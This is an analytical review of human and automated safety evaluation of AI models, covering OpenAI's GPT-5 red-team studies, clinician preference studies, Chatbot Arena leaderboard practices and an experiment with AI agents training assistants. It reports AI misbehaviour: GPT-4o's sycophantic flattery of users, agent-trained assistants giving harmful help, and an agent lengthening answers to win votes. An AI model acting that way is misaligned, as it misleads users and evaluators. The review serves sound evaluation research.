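The controlled experiment partly supports OpenAI's explanation of the red-team result. The gap in helpfulness was nearly the same for the experimental models (23 points) as for GPT-5 and o3 (24 points), so the new training could account for most of it. The gap in average safety score was about half as large for the experimental models (0.06) as for GPT-5 and o3 (0.13), so other changes between o3 and GPT-5 probably contributed to the rest. This division is rough because the same training may affect a more capable model differently.

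A gap of 0.06 on a three-point scale is small, but it is unlikely to be chance. Yuan and colleagues report a significant difference for both pairs of models (p < 0.001). Their test treats the scores as independent, although several reviewers scored each answer. In the worst case, with five reviewers per answer who always agreed, the true standard error would be √5 (about 2.2) times larger. The gap between the experimental models would then fall from 4.9 standard errors to 2.2, still slightly above the usual threshold of 1.96, and the gap between GPT-5 and o3 from 8.7 to 3.9. Differences in strictness between reviewers matter less here than in most studies, because a lenient reviewer raises the scores of both models.

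### Judging safety without a written policy

OpenAI did not show the reviewers its safety policy. The reviewers had a one-line definition of safety and otherwise relied on their own judgement. This makes them a useful check on the policy itself, because they could object to a harmful kind of answer that the policy permits. Training and automated grading might not catch such an answer, since OpenAI had trained both models on the policy's rules and the automated graders used the same rules.

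It also made the comparison fairer to o3. Along with the new training, OpenAI had revised its policy on illicit behaviour. The old version was based on whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and the new one is based on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. A grader applying the revised policy could favour GPT-5 for following rules that o3 had not learned, whereas the reviewers had no reason to favour either approach.

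The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what standard the reviewers applied. One may consider a general description of how thieves steal cars harmless, while another may call it unsafe. The 90% figure could therefore change with a different group of reviewers. The comparison between models is more reliable than either percentage because the same people judged both.

OpenAI's earlier comparison of o1 with GPT-4o shows what testers may count as safety when they have no policy. Some preferred GPT-4o's refusals for being longer and offering explanations or resources. Some marked o1 down for engaging closely with a question about attaching a climbing rope, because the user might rely on the answer too much. On some health questions, testers thought o1 was less safe because it followed OpenAI's policy and resisted inferring a person's traits, even where these were relevant. Giving testers a written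 policy could have made their ratings more uniform, but it would also have hidden this conflict between OpenAI's policy and their judgement.

Yuan and colleagues recruited reviewers with a strong record on professional knowledge work. These reviewers aren't a representative sample, so the paper's claim that policy-free judgements reflect how the general public sees safety goes too far. The reviewers weren't necessarily specialists either. The security professionals in the red team were better placed to recognise a detail that would help an attacker, which an untrained reviewer might overlook in both answers.

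Three to five people judged every pair, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports how often they agreed. The 10% of GPT-5 ratings that were unsafe could therefore mean very different things. With five reviewers per answer, all five might have rated the same 200 of the 2,000 answers unsafe, which would give OpenAI a clear list of failures to fix. Or 1,000 answers might each have received one unsafe rating and four safe ones, which would show widespread disagreement about what counts as harm.

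### What people confirmed about the automated graders

Yuan and colleagues used the human reviews to validate a larger automated evaluation, which had scored four answers per model to each of about 9,000 prompts. The automated graders rated GPT-5 safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, and more helpful on all types of prompt. The human reviewers found a smaller safety gap of 5 points, but their sample included innocent prompts and covered only illicit behaviour, so the smaller gap isn't evidence that the automated scores overstated the difference.

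People who had not seen the policy also found GPT-5 safer and more helpful than o3, and found fewer severe failures in its answers. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came merely from a habit of the graders, such as rewarding a polite phrase.

They don't confirm that the graders were right about individual answers. Two graders can agree that one model fails 10% of the time and another 15% while disagreeing about which answers failed. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to compare human and automated verdicts on the same answers, which the paper doesn't report. OpenAI did publish such a comparison for the grader it used to find factual errors in GPT-5's answers. People agreed with that grader on 75% of claims, and OpenAI's own inspection of the disagreements suggested that the grader had often been right.

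The graders also found that, among the experimental models, the new training made answers slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were mostly minor. The published human results combine all types of prompt, so they neither support nor contradict this finding. A breakdown by the user's apparent intent would have been especially useful, because an occasional failure could do the most harm when the request is malicious.

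### OpenAI's role in the results

OpenAI built all the models in these studies, chose the raters and prompts, wrote the questions and decided which results to publish. It also had a commercial interest in showing that its new model was safer than the old one. The results may still be right, and the random order and hidden names protect against the simplest forms of bias. But OpenAI published summaries instead of individual ratings, so outsiders can't calculate a better interval for the 25 testers, measure agreement among the reviewers or count the shared failures. Anthropic released its 2022 red-team data, which allowed more of this kind of checking.

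Both projects compared GPT-5 with o3, another OpenAI model, so they don't show whether GPT-5 was safer than other companies' models.

There is some outside support from Microsoft, where more than 70 specialists tested GPT-5 for several weeks and judged it at least as safe as o3 in most of the important categories. They also found that its responses to some people in mental or emotional distress could be improved, a problem that a red team focused on violence would be unlikely to find. Microsoft's team was separate from OpenAI's, but Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and has a stake in the result. Selective reporting is less of a worry because OpenAI's system cards also include unfavourable results, such as o1's in the Gray Swan contest.

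### System cards in 2026

OpenAI's more recent system cards give much more space to automated tests. The sections on prohibited content and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mainly report the share of answers that graders found acceptable and the success of simulated attackers. They include no human win rate. OpenAI also took conversations representative of recent ChatGPT use, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of answers, or roughly 1 in 1,800, would break its rules on harassment before other safeguards. OpenAI warns that the method is experimental and sometimes biased, but the method addresses the question that the attack-planning win rate did not answer.

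OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) continues the same approach. In its sections on safe answers and jailbreaks, automated attackers question the model over several turns and adapt to its replies. OpenAI reports how often Astra resists all of a given number of attempts, a demanding measure because one failure means the model fails the whole set.

People still supply some of the difficult test requests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests drawn partly from human red-teaming, but gives no human win rate. People also investigate suspicious scores. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, below its predecessor's 0.943, but OpenAI found that the drop came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

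## Clinicians' preferences and their safety scores

OpenAI's reviewers rated the safety of GPT-5's and o3's answers and also chose between them, but OpenAI published only totals, so outsiders can't tell how often a reviewer preferred the less safe answer of a pair. A medical study from August 2026, *Preferred, Not Safer*, reports this figure for clinicians. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 blinded comparisons of answers from 13 language models, and for about a fifth of these votes the same clinician also scored both answers for safety. The paper concludes that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, but its results for single votes suggest the opposite. Its results for whole models are hard to interpret.

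The votes come from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians write cases and judge how AI models answer them. At CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, 241 clinicians wrote more than 3,700 cases and submitted over 12,500 evaluations, which developers used to train a medical model. If preference and safety diverge, a model trained on such votes could learn to please clinicians without becoming safer. An earlier version of the study, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, made the same argument from 18,685 votes.

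### Two judgements from one clinician

Clinicians on MOOVE choose between two answers without seeing the models' names. They also score each answer on criteria such as harmlessness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. A score of +2 means strong performance, +1 means minor issues and 0 means mixed adequacy. A score of -1 means the answer could mislead or leaves out something important, and -2 means it is dangerous or seriously misleading. The failure rate counts both negative scores, so it includes many answers that are not dangerous.

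Suppose one doctor prefers answer A and another scores answer B as safer. The first doctor may have ignored safety, or the two may disagree about which answer is safer. Such disagreement is common on MOOVE. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) compared the votes of 204 of its raters with the consensus of the others. The average kappa was 0.32 with ties and 0.54 without them. Disagreement between people can't explain a mismatch when the same person gives both the vote and the scores.

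The drawback is that a clinician's vote and safety scores can influence each other. A clinician who has just chosen A may score it higher on everything, which would make preference and safety look more closely related than they are. A clinician who doesn't know about a drug interaction will get both the vote and the score wrong. The study therefore tests whether clinicians vote for the answer they consider safer, not whether that answer would be safe for a patient.

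### What the 46% contains

In 46.0% of votes, the clinician gave the chosen answer no higher a score for harmlessness than the rejected one. Elhassan and colleagues call this the non-informativeness rate and say that these votes carry no positive safety signal. They also report a contradiction rate, the share of votes in which the chosen answer scored strictly lower, which was only 4.0%. The other 42.0% were ties. Subtracting in the same way for each criterion gives the full picture:

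| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower | Chosen answer higher, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 96% |

When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time. Because 42% of comparisons were ties, a clinician who always chose the more harmless answer would still have a non-informativeness rate of 42%. One who chose at random would have a rate of 71%, which is the ties plus half of the remaining votes. The actual rate was 46%, close to the minimum of 42%.

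Ties are also unavoidable on a five-point scale when most answers are reasonably good. If both answers score +2, the clinician has no safer answer to choose, and nothing has gone wrong. If both score -2, both have failed, and the patient is at risk whichever answer wins. The published rates count both kinds of tie alike. Reporting them separately would show how often clinicians had to choose between two unsafe answers.

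The harmlessness figures are based on the 5,162 votes (19% of the total) for which both answers had scores. These votes may not represent the rest if clinicians were more likely to score some kinds of case than others.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found a similar pattern in MOOVE data. On average, clinicians scored the chosen answer 0.76 points higher than the rejected one for harmlessness, and 1.05 points higher for relevance and completeness. An automated grader's harmlessness scores on the same task differed by only 0.03 points. Its votes agreed with the clinicians' consensus almost as well as a typical clinician's did, so checking only the votes would not have shown how little its safety scores distinguished between answers. The researchers advise against using the grader to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

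### The most preferred model

Elhassan and colleagues found that the model clinicians preferred most had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%. The second most preferred model, which the paper describes as more conservative, had a rate of 7.2%. Two models at the top of a preference ranking can therefore have very different failure rates, though this example doesn't show that clinicians prefer unsafe models.

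A broader test is whether preference and safety put all the models in a similar order. The paper lists a preference rank and a failure rate for 12 models. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's place in the preference ranking and its place when the models are ordered from the lowest failure rate to the highest. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and -1 means that one reverses the other. For these 12 models, the squared differences add up to about 270, so

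ρ = 1 − 6 × 270 / 1,716 ≈ 0.06

Pearson's correlation, which uses the failure rates themselves instead of their order, is 0.11. Both correlations are close to zero, but the paper describes the association between preference and safety as negative and prints a correlation of -0.61 with one of its figures. Calculating the correlation from the listed results does not give that number. Another of the paper's tables gives much weaker correlations between preference and harmlessness, 0.25 among short answers and -0.14 among long ones.

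Twelve models are too few to show whether preference rank and failure rate are related. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.11 runs from about -0.50 to 0.64, which is consistent with no relationship or a moderate one in either direction. Leaving out one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, raises Spearman's correlation from 0.06 to 0.34.

### Models that faced different cases

Agreement in single votes was 93%, but the correlation between models was near zero, probably because the two answers in a vote always address the same case, while the failure rates of two models can come from different cases. Specialties chose models that suited their work, and clinicians gave complex cases more often to models that can read images.

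Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 30% of pathology cases and 2% of questions about reproductive health. If pathology makes up half of the first model's cases, its failure rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%. If it makes up a fifth of the second model's cases, the rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%. The first model looks twice as dangerous only because it was tested on a larger share of pathology cases. It could still rank higher in preference, because that ranking compares it with rivals on the same difficult cases.

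The study's figures of 18.0% and 7.2% could have arisen in this way, though only if the imbalance were large. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call the model-level figures descriptive summaries. They still conclude that the gap between the two models is relevant to deployment, but that claim requires comparing the models on the same cases.

The absolute rates should also be treated with caution because the paper's tables don't match. The harmlessness failure rate is 22.0% for short cases and 36.9% for long ones, both higher than the rate for any model listed. That would be impossible if the tables averaged over the same answers, so they must use different samples or count failures differently.

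### Failures hidden by averages

The differences between specialties are much larger than those between models:

| Specialty | Answers | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | 1,226 | 24.4% | 86.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 31.2% | 36.2% |
| Diagnostics | 52 | 25.0% | 32.7% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Endocrinology | 218 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
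| General surgery | 41 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the electrocardiogram failures were misreadings of the trace, and clinicians gave a failing score for harmlessness to only about a quarter of the answers. The models tested on these images included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the result is weak evidence of how well newer models read them.

The perfect record in general surgery is weak evidence because it covers only 41 answers. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%.

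An average can obscure failures even within a specialty. Infectious diseases had one of the highest average harmlessness scores, 1.41, but its average fell to -0.19 on cases longer than 114 words. Only about eight of the specialty's 44 cases were longer than 57 words, so the lower average comes from very few cases. Across all specialties, longer cases also had higher failure rates, yet the models refused or referred the user elsewhere in fewer than 3% of answers to both short and long cases.

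These results are a good reason to report safety by specialty and difficulty. They don't show that preference is a worse measure than others, because an overall safety score would hide these failures too. A hospital that wants an assistant for its pathologists would learn little from a model's average harmlessness across all of medicine.

### What predicts a clinician's vote

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to find out what clinicians were rewarding. They fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability that a clinician will choose one answer over the other from the differences between them. They measured how well each regression fitted the votes with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

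R² = 1 − (log-likelihood with the features) / (log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood is higher when the regression gives more probability to the choices clinicians made. If the regression without features gives each answer an even chance, an R² corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5^(1 − R²) for the actual choice.

| Features | R² | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
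|---|---|---|
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper adds up the separate R² values, assigns 48.3% of the total to safety and 51.6% to what it calls surface features, and concludes that surface features outweigh safety. But accuracy and harmlessness alone predict the votes very well, and the difference between 0.551 for safety and 0.588 for surface features is small.

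The shares also don't account for the overlap between the safety scores and the surface features. Adding the safety scores to the surface features raises R² from 0.588 to 0.731, a gain of 0.143, while adding the surface features to the safety scores raises it by 0.180. The remaining 0.408, more than half of what the full regression explains, could come from either group. Some overlap is expected because answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also tended to score lower on everything else. Clinicians would add to the overlap if they scored their favourite answers generously on every criterion.

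Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable. If an assistant adds the missing warning about bleeding to its answer on warfarin and ibuprofen, the answer becomes longer, more complete and safer. Most of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM* were omissions, and doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of its cases. A doctor who prefers the more complete answer may therefore be choosing the safer one.

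Clinicians' explanations leave the same ambiguity. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians who asked models their own questions. Clinicians cited depth and detail in about a third of the 153 votes that came with a reason, and accuracy in about a fifth. One clinician who cited detail praised an answer for covering patients who also have psoriasis, a condition that could easily affect whether a treatment is safe.

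Presentation has some influence on which answers clinicians prefer. The median length of preferred answers in *MedArena* was 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, and preferred answers were also longer in MOOVE. Members of the public also prefer longer answers. But length had no significant effect once the MedArena analysis accounted for formatting and the models' overall strengths, while bold text still made an answer more likely to win. The clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair, and some may have relied on formatting to find the main points. MedArena did not collect safety scores, so it can't show whether well-presented but wrong answers won.

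The regression shows only that refusal and escalation explain few votes. Both were rare, so they could not have decided many comparisons even if clinicians cared about them a great deal.

### The safety-adjusted ranking

To make the ranking reflect safety, Elhassan and colleagues adjust the Bradley–Terry model so that a clinician's safety scores can override their vote. For example, a clinician might choose answer A for its clear explanation but score it -1 for harmlessness and give answer B +1. An ordinary ranking counts this as a win for A, but the adjustment helps B because A's failing score outweighs the preference. They report that several more conservative models moved up and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down.

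If the adjustment changes only votes in which the chosen answer scored lower, it can affect few votes. The contradiction rates for harmlessness and accuracy add up to 6.1%, or about 315 of the votes with scores. Changing that many votes can reorder models of similar strength, but Elhassan and colleagues note that the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap. Some of the movement may therefore be noise. The adjusted ranking also doesn't correct for the different cases each model faced, and the researchers warn against treating it as a definitive safety ranking.

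The adjustment is still useful when a team needs a single ranking and already has the scores, because it prevents a model from gaining credit for an answer that the clinician who chose it considered unsafe. But like any Bradley–Terry ranking, the result is relative, so it doesn't show how often a model fails. If the two answers in a vote scored -1 and -2 for harmlessness instead of +2 and +1, the clinician could still choose the same one and the contradiction rate would be the same, but both answers would be failures.

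A model can rank first in clinicians' preferences and still fail too often to be usable. This is a stronger argument against using preference as a measure of safety than the 46% figure, because clinicians usually voted for the answer they considered safer when they saw a difference.

MedArena lets clinicians reject both answers, and some wrote in their comments that both models had misidentified a microscope image. Counting such rejections separately would reveal some shared failures. A reliable failure rate also requires every model to answer the same cases. *First, do NOHARM* gave every model the same 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Its physicians rated specific actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. Ten cases are too few to rule out a dangerous weakness in one specialty. To show with 95% confidence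 that a model fails on fewer than 1% of cases in a specialty, a hospital would need to test it on about 300 randomly chosen cases and find no failures.

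## Public voting on anonymous models

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, collects votes from anyone who visits, whereas MOOVE collects them from clinicians. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publish the resulting scores as a leaderboard. They renamed the site LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena.

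### The case for public votes

Developers can train on the questions in a fixed test, on purpose or by accident, and a high score then proves little. Arena's visitors write new prompts every day, which makes it harder to prepare answers in advance. They also judge answers to their own questions, so they can often tell better than a crowdworker whether an answer was useful.

Paid studies can't match Arena's scale. The site had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries by January 2026, according to LMArena (2026). In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from about three months of 2025. Arena's visitors vote for free, whereas few teams could afford to pay for the nearly 20,000 comparisons needed to detect a win rate of 51%.

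The prompts are less varied than the number of visitors suggests. About 30% concerned programming or AI, so the ranking partly reflects what developers want. More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner for 79% of these, although the two answers often hardly differed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025.

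### Private testing and unequal access to data

Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers identified which company owned each anonymous model by asking the model who had made it, so the counts are estimates.

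Choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates a model's strength, because the highest score is usually due partly to luck. Suppose a company tests 50 equally good versions and each receives 3,000 votes. The standard error of each win rate is 0.5/√3,000, or about 0.9 percentage points, which is roughly 6 Elo points. The highest of the 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 Elo points.

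Arena gives a similar estimate of 11 points for the same numbers of versions and votes. A gain of either size would raise a win rate of 50% to about 52%. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Choosing a version that really is better at winning votes is not a statistical error.

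The researchers also submitted the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But this noise gives a company that can hide its lower score an advantage over one that submits a single version.

Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let companies test several private versions of a model and receive the results privately. Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after its release. These votes remove the part of the score that was due to luck, but they don't show how many versions the company tried or how the others scored.

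Meta's entry for Llama 4 caused a separate problem. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry to suit human preferences. Arena then said it was adding the version from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In another post, Willison argued that Arena's first reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not address unpublished scores.

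Companies whose models appear more often also receive more prompts, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7%. Arena disputed a figure of about 9% for open models and gave its own, 40.9%, but the 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings it to nearly 39%, close to Arena's count. Arena also says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

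To test how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of it. The version with none won 23.5% of comparisons against one of Meta's Llama models on 500 Arena prompts, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. As Arena points out, an automated grader judged these comparisons, so the gain in human votes could be smaller. Still, the experiment is reasonable evidence that a company can use Arena's data to make its model better at Arena's kind of question without making it better in general.

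Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies, including some that it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026. This is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that payment affects a model's rank.

### The RSI Arena experiment

Arena's public ranking does not show how training on votes affects a model's safety. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both ranking and safety in an experiment with AI agents as the developers. Ten AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, each trained an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model, which could continue text but had not learned to act as an assistant.

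Each agent had up to six days and 1,000 hours of processor time. It was told to train the strongest model it could and warned that people would judge the result. The instructions included nothing about safety.

People then compared the assistants for four days, at a conference in San Francisco and online, on a site modelled on Chatbot Arena. On the third day, the researchers added NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, as a reference. In the second stage, each agent received the questions, answers and votes from 213 to 276 of its assistant's comparisons. It had three more days to improve the assistant, and people then voted on the new versions.

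The researchers rejected votes cast too quickly for the voter to have read both answers. If most votes from a browser failed this check, they rejected all votes from that browser. They also excluded the organisers' votes. To test voters' attention, they included some comparisons in which one answer was off topic.

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 1,685 | 1,444 |
| Votes accepted | 1,291 | 1,319 |
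| One answer better | 1,003 | 1,002 |
| Tie | 159 | 183 |
| Both bad | 129 | 134 |
| Attention checks passed | 100 of 102 | 161 of 167 |

The voters were clearly reading the answers, but the checks don't show that they would have noticed a dangerous one, because a wrong dose of medicine is much harder to spot than an off-topic answer.

About one in ten accepted votes rejected both answers, but such a vote counts in the ratings as half a win for each model, the same as a tie between two good answers.

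### Correcting for length and formatting

The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first stage. It won 57% when the two answers were similar in length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of this preference was probably sensible, because the assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens, and many questions need more than that.

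To separate style from the rest of an answer's appeal, Huang and colleagues added four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. Arena's leaderboard has used the same kind of correction by default since May 2025. With the values from the first stage, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + 0.17 × length + 0.29 × lists + 0.22 × bold − 0.01 × headers)))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, and the four words stand for differences between their answers in their numbers of tokens, list items, bold passages and headers. Each difference is A's count minus B's, divided by the sum of the two. If A's answer has 400 tokens and B's has 100, the difference in length is 300/500 = 0.6. The researchers then rescaled the differences so that 1 means one standard deviation.

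Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A's answer exceeds B's by one standard deviation in each of length, list items and bold text. The style terms add up to 0.68, so the formula gives A a 66% chance of winning. If A wins about that often with such answers, the formula attributes the extra wins to style and leaves A's strength unchanged. A program estimates the strengths and the four style values together from the votes.

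Length alone may have mattered less than the 72% suggests, because longer answers can also contain more lists and bold text. In the first stage, the 95% interval for the length term ran from −0.04 to 0.37, so length could have had no effect. The effect was clearer in the second stage, where the length term was 0.39.

The correction changed the order at the top. On the researchers' scale, a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes.

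| Assistant | First stage, uncorrected → corrected | Second stage, uncorrected → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own | 1,182 → 1,094 | 1,134 → 1,054 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 → 1,095 | 1,041 → 1,061 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 → 887 | 1,053 → 1,019 |

The corrected ratings estimate which answers people would have preferred if the answers had matched in length and formatting. After this correction, the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra drew level with NVIDIA's, but only in the sense that the votes couldn't separate them, because the interval for NVIDIA's rating in the first stage ran from 990 to 1,200. People still preferred the actual answers from NVIDIA's assistant, which won 39 of 65 direct comparisons and lost 18 in an extra round after the second stage.

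The same method can correct for other biases. Arena added two terms in May 2026 for comparisons that begin inside an ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the company whose model answered earlier in the chat.

### Why the corrected rating does not measure safety

Visitors voted for the better answer, so their votes aren't judgements about harm, even after correction for style. Suppose a visitor asks for a message that will trick a relative out of their savings. One assistant writes it, the other refuses, and the visitor votes for the message. If the message is longer than the refusal, the correction reduces how much credit the first assistant gets, but the vote still counts in that assistant's favour.

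The correction can also give a safer answer too little credit. If an assistant adds the missing warning about warfarin as another list item, and voters prefer its answer because of that warning, the formula will attribute part of the win to length and formatting.

Most voters probably never saw how the assistants handled a dangerous request. Of the questions the researchers could sort by type, 70% asked for analysis, explanations, facts, advice or mathematics. A model that helps with crimes can do very well on such questions. In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index, which uses records of agents at work to measure failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

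### Safety before anyone had voted

Huang and colleagues ran four safety tests in each stage. One of them, StrongREJECT, contains 313 harmful requests, and an automated grader scores from 0 to 100 how much useful help the assistant gives. NVIDIA's assistant scored 1.0 and the base model 16.9. The table lists the assistants by their corrected rating in the first stage. The last column shows how much each one's rating rose or fell relative to NVIDIA's in the second stage.

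| Agent that trained the assistant | Human rating, first stage | Harmful help, first → second stage | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,095 | 1.2 → 0.6 | +6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,038 | 34.4 → 32.9 | +10 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,025 | 1.2 → 0.3 | −14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 1.2 → 1.7 | +9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1,002 | 2.6 → 24.5 | +68 |
| Kimi K3 | 982 | 1.0 → 1.2 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 981 | 43.6 → 36.2 | +45 |
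| Muse Spark 1.3 | 938 | 31.4 → 24.3 | +60 |
| Step 5 Preview | 934 | 0.0 → 0.0 | +98 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 887 | 12.2 → 1.2 | +172 |

In the first stage, the assistants trained by Gemini, Grok and Muse gave more harmful help than the base model. Votes can't have caused this, because the agents had not yet received any. The assistant trained by Grok still had the second-highest human rating of the ten.

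The assistants trained by Grok and Muse gave about twice as much harmful help as the base model, even though they refused slightly more of the harmful requests (63% and 64%, compared with 61%). This was because the base model's answers were seldom useful when it did not refuse. Refusal rates alone would therefore have hidden much of the problem. Training had made these two assistants more capable without teaching them to refuse reliably. NVIDIA's assistant refused 99% of the requests.

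The other tests gave different results. FORTRESS measures the risk in answers to hostile prompts about national security and public safety. The assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra, which barely helped on StrongREJECT, gave the riskiest answers of the ten on FORTRESS. The one trained by Step 5 Preview gave the least risky, but it also refused 22.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA's assistant.

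The next table gives Spearman's correlations between the human ratings and the safety test scores, calculated from the published results for the ten assistants in the first stage. A positive value means that people tended to prefer the safer assistants.

| Test | Uncorrected rating | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful help) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| FORTRESS (risk under attack) | −0.54 | −0.55 |
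| MASK (honesty under pressure to lie) | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| BBQ (questions that invite social bias) | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Correcting for style hardly changed any of these values. With only ten assistants, a correlation must be above about 0.65 or below about -0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, and only the one for BBQ was. BBQ is scored on accuracy, so more capable assistants may have done better on it because they understood the questions.

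The other three results are inconclusive. For StrongREJECT, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be moderately strong in either direction. The study therefore shows only that these votes were a poor guide to which assistants gave harmful help, not that preference and safety are unrelated.

### Safety after the agents received the votes

In the second stage, eight of the ten assistants improved relative to NVIDIA's in the corrected ratings. The one trained by DeepSeek gained most, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. One agent concluded from its votes that length was "the only lever" and encouraged longer answers. But longer answers don't explain every gain, since the assistant trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

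MiniMax's assistant gained 68 points in the public vote while its score for harmful help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. This is strong evidence that a rising preference score can hide a serious loss of safety, but it doesn't show that the votes caused the loss.

The agent's description of its work suggests that the votes were not the cause. It reported that it did not train on them and instead used its assistant's answers to public chat prompts and mathematics problems. That training may have weakened the assistant's refusals, but the researchers did not test this explanation or check that part of the description. The other nine agents reported that they did train on their votes. None of their assistants' scores for harmful help rose by more than half a point, and three fell by at least seven points.

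Those improvements don't show that votes make models safer either. Every agent had three more days and could use other data, and the instructions still did not mention safety. To isolate the effect of the votes, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment several times, with each agent also training a second copy of its assistant for the same time without the votes.

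## Human grading of ChatGPT after release

Most of the agents in the RSI Arena experiment trained their assistants on votes from the public. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that any user can give its answers. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, the company updated GPT-4o, its default model. Users had liked the new version in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Six months later, OpenAI published a review in which clinicians graded ChatGPT's answers to people in mental distress.

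### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explained the episode in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
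|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier GPT-4o update, known internally as GG |
| 24–25 April | It replaces GG with a new version, HH |
| 27 April | It decides to withdraw HH and changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| 28 April | It starts returning users to GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | It publishes the longer explanation |

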